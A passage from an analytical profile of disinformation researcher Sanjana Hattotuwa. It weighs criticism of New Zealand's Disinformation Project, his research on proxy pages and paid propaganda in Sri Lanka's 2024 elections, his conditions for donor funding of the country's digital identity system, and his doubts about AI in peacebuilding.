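His objection to the concept is more serious, because the project's definitions are open to it. Hannah and colleagues separated disinformation from misinformation by whether the creator meant harm, and added "malinformation", or true information used with ill intent. They then referred to all three as "mis- and disinformation", so a reader cannot tell from their totals how much of the material was false, or how much was deliberately false. Intent is hard to judge from a post, and a critic can reasonably ask who should judge it.

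Before the project closed, Hattotuwa said in the Otago profile that people were weaponising "free speech" arguments to defend content that incites hate and harm. This is a reply to those who would excuse incitement, but it does not settle how researchers should classify the many posts that fall short of it.

The charge of censorship is harder to support. Ayling did not name any speech that authorities had banned because of the project. The project did seek changes to the rules in its misogyny report, which it sent to ministers and MPs in 2022. According to DPMC's summary, the report's six recommendations included a full review of legal remedies, a broader approach to regulating content, and a non-government body to oversee "information disorders and their impacts". As DPMC described them, none of these would ban an opinion, but someone who distrusts official limits on speech could reasonably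 oppose them.

The project's researchers published totals and graphs in the occupation paper, but an outsider would need the full list of pages and the underlying posts to repeat the counts. Publishing those posts could have exposed the people who wrote them. The project could instead have given independent researchers controlled access.

### Government money

Ayling also alleged that taxpayers' money was paying for the project's "nonsense mission". The project did receive small amounts of public money. DPMC's *Official Information Act request for amount of funding for the Disinformation Project* (2023) lists NZ$750 for 2020/21, $3,143 for 2021/22 and $27,187.50 for 2022/23, a total of $31,080.50. The first two payments were for taking part in a working group on violent extremism, and the last was for three reports.

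Two of the reports covered false stories then circulating about COVID-19, and the third examined how disinformation affected Māori. DPMC's COVID-19 staff used the reports in planning public communications. The contract barred the project from proposing policy or sharing the work with anyone else, and required it to define its key terms in every report to avoid appearing biased. When the project's director sent a revised format in July 2022, she acknowledged officials' feedback about "length and perceived objectivity". DPMC at first withheld the report on Māori in full, then released it in May 2023 (DPMC, 2023).

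A critic could reasonably worry that a paid government adviser was also commenting publicly on the government's opponents. In its July report, however, the project warned that the Ministry of Health's own communications were giving people who spread disinformation another tool for stirring up fear.

In December 2022 the Cabinet set aside a much larger sum, $4.9 million, for other work on disinformation, according to DPMC's *Official Information Act request relating to Multi-Stakeholder Group and The Disinformation Project* (2026). The programme included an advisory group, which first met in July 2023. DPMC said in *Official Information Act request relating to Information relating to the Multi-Stakeholder Group* (2026) that one member of the group had also been involved with The Disinformation Project, but that the two bodies had no formal relationship. DPMC had held no contract with the project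 since 2022, so Ayling was wrong to write in October 2024 as if the department were still paying for it. DPMC's figures do not cover other agencies, or any support that came through Te Pūnaha Matatini.

In 2025 someone asked the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) for documents about the project's funding, and about any money the ministry itself had received from the US government. MFAT's reply, *OIA 30054* (2025), states that the ministry held nothing on the project's funding and had received no US government money. This is weak evidence about the project, because a foreign ministry would not necessarily know who was paying a private research group, but it gives no support to the idea that the project had American backing.

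### Closure

The project closed on 3 October 2024. In its statement, the team gave only one direct reason, that its "small team moves on to new things" (The Disinformation Project, 2024). It also complained that X and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, were part of a trend of companies cutting off data that independent researchers needed. The team did not say that this had forced the closure, though it must have made the work harder.

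Ayling said the project had collapsed because its opponents had won the argument. He offered no evidence for this, and neither he nor the project gave figures for its income in its last year.

In its closing statement, the team said the problem was much worse than in 2020. It said networks that had grown during the pandemic now had deep ties to far-right and neo-Nazi groups, and that anti-Māori racism had increased markedly. The team estimated that harmful material was reaching hundreds of thousands of New Zealanders every day. It called this estimate conservative but did not explain its method, and its earlier Telegram totals had counted subscriptions rather than people.

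Hannah moved on to broader work on sustainability, social cohesion and gender-based violence involving technology. Hattotuwa continued to study New Zealand's social media daily and offered private briefings on influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to shape what people believe or feel.

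## Elections, digital identity and AI: his work since 2024

Hattotuwa has worked independently since The Disinformation Project closed in October 2024. He remains a Special Advisor to the ICT4Peace Foundation, according to GlobalDev, and the newspapers that published him in February 2026 named no new employer. GlobalDev also credits him with over 180 publications between late 2023 and mid-2025. That count is a poor measure of his output since the project closed, because it includes podcasts and confidential security briefs and about half of the period came before the closure.

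### The 2024 elections

Sri Lanka elected a president in September 2024 and a parliament in November. Anura Kumara Dissanayake, leader of the National People's Power (NPP), an alliance built around the JVP, won the presidency. The other leading candidates were Ranil Wickremesinghe, the incumbent, and Sajith Premadasa of the SJB, the main opposition party.

In an interview with Samaraweera (2026), *Elections and info disorders*, Hattotuwa described how the campaigns used Facebook. Administrators built audiences with entertainment or gossip, then switched to partisan material, sometimes overnight. This creates a proxy page, which looks independent but carries campaign material. Such pages are valuable because memes have become the campaign message for most younger voters who skip debates and rallies, according to *How meme pages, anonymous accounts shape polls* (Samaraweera, 2025).

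Campaigns often paid the administrators in cash. Meta's public Ad Library lists political advertisements that customers pay Meta to show on Facebook. If an administrator takes cash to publish an ordinary post, neither the post nor the payment appears there.

Hattotuwa thinks people are persuaded mostly through emotion. He uses the phrase "limbic engagement" for content that makes people afraid, outraged or loyal to their group before they stop to think. Such content may contain no false statements for fact-checkers to correct.

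He had collected examples in *The viral spread of propaganda on Facebook* (2024), an article he wrote about two weeks before the presidential vote. One post shows how the parts fit together:

1. The SJB claimed, in a long Sinhala post, that JVP leaders knew they would lose and were preparing their supporters for bloodshed and arson. It recalled the JVP's violence of 1988 and 1989 and urged people to vote early for Premadasa.
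2. The same post appeared on 39 accounts. Hattotuwa found it with Meta's Content Library, a research tool, by looking for matching material that seemingly unconnected accounts had published at about the same time.
3. The post was not in the Ad Library, because the accounts had published it as ordinary content.
4. Every reaction or share would have helped it spread, since Facebook favours posts that people engage with.
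5. A fact-checker could test what the post said about the 1980s, but not its prediction of what JVP leaders would do after losing.

The evidence for payment is the weakest part of this. Hattotuwa knew of the cash trade from his own dealings with the administrators of leading meme and gossip pages, and he estimated it at tens of millions of rupees at least. He did not link a payment to this post, and 39 party supporters could have copied it without being paid. His account of the pages has some outside support. Darshatha Gamage of Hashtag Generation, a group that monitored campaign finance, told The Sunday Times that campaigns seemed to be using many popular pages (*Election Commission flags political content tripwires on social media platforms*).

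It is less clear how much of this was new. In 2026 Hattotuwa called the difference between the 2019 and 2024 elections "striking and concerning", but in September 2024 he had written that the same kinds of coordination were back and that the cash payments mirrored those of 2019. Researchers' access had clearly changed, because Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in August 2024. Hattotuwa wrote in Groundviews (2024) that this made each candidate's proxy accounts "near impossible to study". His September examples show that some study was still possible with Meta's Content Library, though he considered it a very poor substitute.

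He also told Samaraweera that campaigns no longer need outright falsehoods. Campaigns still used them, however. Fabricated postal-vote results circulated in professional-looking infographics, and fact-checkers' corrections reached far fewer people. One post supporting Wickremesinghe cited an unnamed survey that gave him 7.05 million votes, but he finished third.

Some falsehoods came from "pink slime" sites, which imitate ordinary news outlets. One published an unverified story that a former soldier had threatened the army and police on the NPP's behalf, and included his home address and national identity number. It also ran a letter, attributed to the NPP, complaining about the story. Hattotuwa later said such sites fact-check their own disinformation to confuse people further. He may be right, but a site run only for clicks would also have a reason to publish both the story and the letter.

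He said Sri Lankan researchers were the first to document pink slime operations, proxy page networks and "chameleon ads", which exploit gaps in moderation, and that all three had since appeared in other democracies. He gave no evidence for this, and American writers were already using "pink slime" for imitation local news in the 2010s.

His most hopeful finding was that Dissanayake's posts drew five times as many Facebook shares as those of Wickremesinghe and Premadasa combined. Hattotuwa took this as a sign of genuine popular support, which Dissanayake's victory makes plausible. But he had also found the same pro-NPP post on 40 accounts and written that hidden campaign money helped all the leading candidates, so some of the shares may have come from coordinated pages.

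### Two figures without a source

Hattotuwa told Samaraweera that a text-message campaign in 2024 reached all 27.6 million registered mobile numbers without consent. That count is plausible, since CEIC's *Sri Lanka Telecommunication Statistics*, which uses central bank data, lists 28,986,361 mobile subscribers in 2023. The country has about 22 million people, so many must have more than one number.

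It is much harder to show that every number received a text. *Propaganda texts to phones* (Samaraweera, 2024) reports that before the parliamentary election, the telecommunications regulator asked phone companies to explain the messages candidates were sending. The Election Commission's chair said he was getting them too. In the Daily Mirror's *Public peppered with Parliamentary election promotional SMS* (2024), a man in Kalutara reported 15 messages, some from candidates in other districts. A phone company spokesman said candidates could buy bulk messages to numbers served by the towers in a chosen area. That sounds more like many local campaigns than one national mailing. Neither newspaper gave a total. Hattotuwa may have had another campaign in mind, since he also said incumbents could use the state's text-message systems to reach millions.

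The phone company Dialog disputed the lack of consent, saying that outside senders had to confirm that recipients had agreed. Several recipients told the Daily Mirror that they did not know how candidates had got their numbers. Sri Lanka had passed a data protection law in 2022, but the section requiring consent was not yet in force.

Hattotuwa also said that 70 per cent of users who engaged with election content read only the headline before sharing it, but he did not say who had measured this, or where. The figure makes sense for links to news articles, which people can share without opening, but not for the SJB post, which had no article behind it, or for most memes.

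### Campaign money and speech laws

If much of the manipulation involves no false statement, a ban on falsehoods would miss it. Hattotuwa also thinks it dangerous to let any authority decide what political speech is acceptable during an election. He would instead make the networks and the money visible. The Election Commission would get a unit to track coordinated pages and spending during campaigns. Parliament would count ordinary posts that a campaign paid for as campaign spending, and close the loophole that lets individuals run supposedly independent campaigns without reporting their costs. Meta would have to disclose coordinated posts as well as advertisements.

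This would be hard to enforce. An analyst can find 39 matching posts online, but cash leaves few records, so investigators would probably need information from administrators. In October 2024 Hattotuwa told Udupa, in *How Sri Lanka's Laws Are Enabling Hate Speech and Disinformation*, that the Commission was "a part of the problem" and had no understanding of the subject. He said that no candidate had yet accounted for spending in the presidential election, the first under a new campaign finance law. The unit would also be a state body monitoring political networks in real time, and he has not explained what would stop it from watching the opposition more closely than the government.

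His own models also involve some intervention in speech. He praised Mexico's agreement with Facebook for flagging content during elections. In his essay for ICIP, he wanted platforms to slow the spread of false and inflammatory posts during crises, which is milder than banning them but still requires someone to judge their content.

Democracy Reporting International, a non-partisan organisation that works on elections, agreed with Hattotuwa about monitoring and platform transparency, but also recommended enforceable rules on AI-generated political content. Its study, which the Daily FT summarised in *New study warns of moderate to high AI-driven risks to electoral integrity* (2026), found few documented cases of AI misuse so far. Hattotuwa did not mention AI-generated content in his interview on the elections, and the methods he described can work without it. A parliamentary committee is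 now reviewing the election laws and took public submissions until 15 July 2026, according to The Island's *Public invited to submit proposals on election law reforms* (2026).

His distrust of speech laws comes partly from how Sri Lanka has used them. He considers the text of the 2007 ICCPR Act, named after the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, fairly progressive. But he told Udupa that the authorities had used it to jail poets, writers and activists instead of people who promoted hatred.

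Hattotuwa called the Online Safety Act of 2024, which the government presented as protection for women and children, an assault on freedom of expression. According to Digital Watch, the Act gives a commission powers against broadly defined "prohibited statements", and critics say these powers could lead to orders to remove content or disable access. Hattotuwa stressed that the Act also applies to people abroad. He thought it would harm Tamils most, because they had relied on social media to discuss accountability for war crimes.

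He also opposes blocking social media in an emergency. When the government did so after the Easter Sunday bombings of 2019, the block also hindered posts about people of different faiths sheltering one another. Hattotuwa said he had yet to find evidence that such blocks produced a lasting fall in violence. They may still help in some cases, but without that evidence the burden of proof is on the governments that use them.

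Hattotuwa still sees a role for the state, because he thinks the platforms oversee themselves badly or not at all. He suggested laws that would force companies to open their data and account for what they do about harm. He named the European Union's Digital Services Act as one possible route but did not call it a desirable model, and he warned that such laws rely on a government that wants less disinformation.

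### Digital identity

Sri Lanka's government is also building a national digital identity system that will hold biometric data. The system is an example of digital public infrastructure, which means state-backed digital systems, such as identity and payments, on which other services are built. In *Digitalisation without rights protections*, Hattotuwa (2026) argued that foreign donors should pay for such systems only after an independent party has verified that protections are in place.

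He began with a talk he had given in January 2026 to around 60 officials, teachers, students and civil society leaders in Moneragala. None of them knew about the government's 30-billion-rupee digitalisation programme. He wrote that no official document about the identity system was online in Sinhala or Tamil, the languages most Sri Lankans speak. The audience was too small and local to represent the country, but these were educated people who followed the news.

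He also pointed to Cyclone Ditwah, which killed more than 640 people in late 2025. By his account, Tamil versions of official warnings came twelve hours late, were buried in Sinhala documents or never appeared. He did not show how many deaths this caused. His account is stronger evidence of how the state communicates in Tamil, which matters if people will need to understand a digital system to get services.

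The conditions he wants donors to impose include:

- publication in Sinhala and Tamil before anyone's biometric data is collected
- public consultations in Tamil in the north and east
- a data protection authority with staff, money and powers
- a legal right to refuse, with a paper alternative
- an independent body that can halt the programme

He calls the danger "efficient authoritarianism". A database that links identity to police, tax, immigration and financial records could make services faster, but also make it easier for a future government to follow its critics. Tamils in the north and east have lived under military surveillance for decades, so he expects many to refuse to take part. If many refused, donors would also miss their economic goals. Hattotuwa goes too far in treating the lack of Sinhala and Tamil documents as proof of intent, since neglect could also explain it.

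The government has said it wants a "rights-respecting digital future". In a report published by the Parliament of Sri Lanka (2026), officials described amendments to the data protection law as a first step towards full enforcement. They wrote this before Hattotuwa's article appeared. It supports part of his case, because the law was still not fully in force more than three years after Parliament passed it, while the identity project was moving ahead.

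Hattotuwa did not name the donors or say how much of the 30 billion rupees came from abroad. This matters because a donor can withhold only its own money, and a government could pay for the rest itself. Donors could also object that delay would hurt people who need better services now. His plan also seems at odds with his complaints about Western institutions imposing their ideas on poorer countries, since it would give foreign donors power over an elected government. His best defence is that most of the conditions would give Sri Lankans more say.

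### AI and peacebuilding

In June 2025 Hattotuwa spoke in Bangkok during a UNESCO forum on the ethics of AI. *Lived experience over liked algorithms* (Hattotuwa, 2025), the text of his talk, opens with tools that impressed him. Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run VIEWS, which uses data on past conflicts, politics and economic conditions to identify places at risk of violence up to three years ahead. Aerobotics7 makes drones that, by his account, detect landmines with 95 per cent accuracy, fifty times faster than traditional methods. He did not define accuracy. If it means the drones find 95 of every 100 mines, five remain in the ground, and someone has to search again before farmers can return.

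He then argued that such systems lack the knowledge that peacemaking depends on. An AI system might detect rising ethnic tension without understanding why an insult that means nothing to outsiders humiliates a particular community. Much of what people know about a conflict is in oral histories and rituals that never enter the data. He also thought AI could not draw the oppressed and their oppressors into a shared story of reconciliation, as Nelson Mandela did.

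These are claims about what AI can do, and they date quickly. Hattotuwa phrased several as rhetorical questions and cited no tests. Researchers could test a current model by asking it to explain such insults and having members of the community mark its answers. A failure in 2025 would be weak evidence about a later model. Communities could also record some of the missing histories, if they wanted an AI company to have them.

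His stronger objections are about consent and legitimacy, which more accurate models would not resolve. Even if a system correctly predicted which land settlement two villages would accept, the villagers would not have agreed to it, and they would have less reason to keep a settlement they had no part in making. Hattotuwa wants people affected by violence to help design the tools and to say what they mean by peace.

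His worry about Western assumptions has elements of both. A system trained on Western peace agreements might favour signed documents and overlook traditional reconciliation. Developers could partly fix this with other data, but data cannot settle whose idea of peace the system should serve. Technical progress makes the surveillance problem worse. Facial recognition that might help monitor a peace agreement has also helped the Chinese authorities persecute Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and greater accuracy would make it more effective for both purposes.

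In the ICIP essay, Hattotuwa wrote that AI should add to mediators' abilities without replacing them, and that mediators should not trust it just because it sounds authoritative. He also gave examples of simpler technology bringing more people into a peace process. In 2021, for instance, the organisation Build Up used WhatsApp to consult 93 women across 11 governorates of Yemen when they could not meet in person.

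The best reply from those who favour AI starts from the same concern about exclusion. Mathen and Sharma (2025), in *Re-Programming Peace*, argue that AI can bring more people into peace processes and help mediators understand their grievances. A language model can sort ten thousand answers to a question about land, more than a mediator could read, and show where opposing groups agree. TBIJ (2024) reported that peace dialogues had already used language models this way. It also described Akord.ai, a chatbot trained on 1,500 documents about Sudan and meant for young people who want to contribute to peacebuilding but cannot get practical guidance on negotiations. Hattotuwa compares AI with patient, face-to-face work in communities, but many peace talks involve a few leaders in a closed room, and even a flawed online consultation may include more people than that.

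The reply works only if the people left out of the room can get online. In his article on digital identity, Hattotuwa cited a UN economist's figure that 39 per cent of Sri Lankan households are offline. A model can summarise only the answers it receives, and Mathen and Sharma themselves list digital divides and bias among the main problems. Consultation is also easier to do online than bargaining. Miloš Strugar, who runs dialogues between Americans and Russians and between Europeans and Iranians, told Pretti that substantive online negotiation has "obvious limitations" (*Peacemaking and conflict mediation*, 2026).

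Both sides accept that people should make the decisions, but they differ more over whether the tools can be neutral. Martin Wählisch, in the University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker*, wants AI built into peace processes, provided that designers think about whom it serves. Participants at a workshop that CMI (2025) helped organise thought AI could be a "neutral enabler" if mediators used it responsibly. Hattotuwa insists that code is never neutral. For example, if one villager wants her land back and another wants compensation for his, a program that sorts opinions has to count them as agreeing or disagreeing, and either choice could help one side in the talks.
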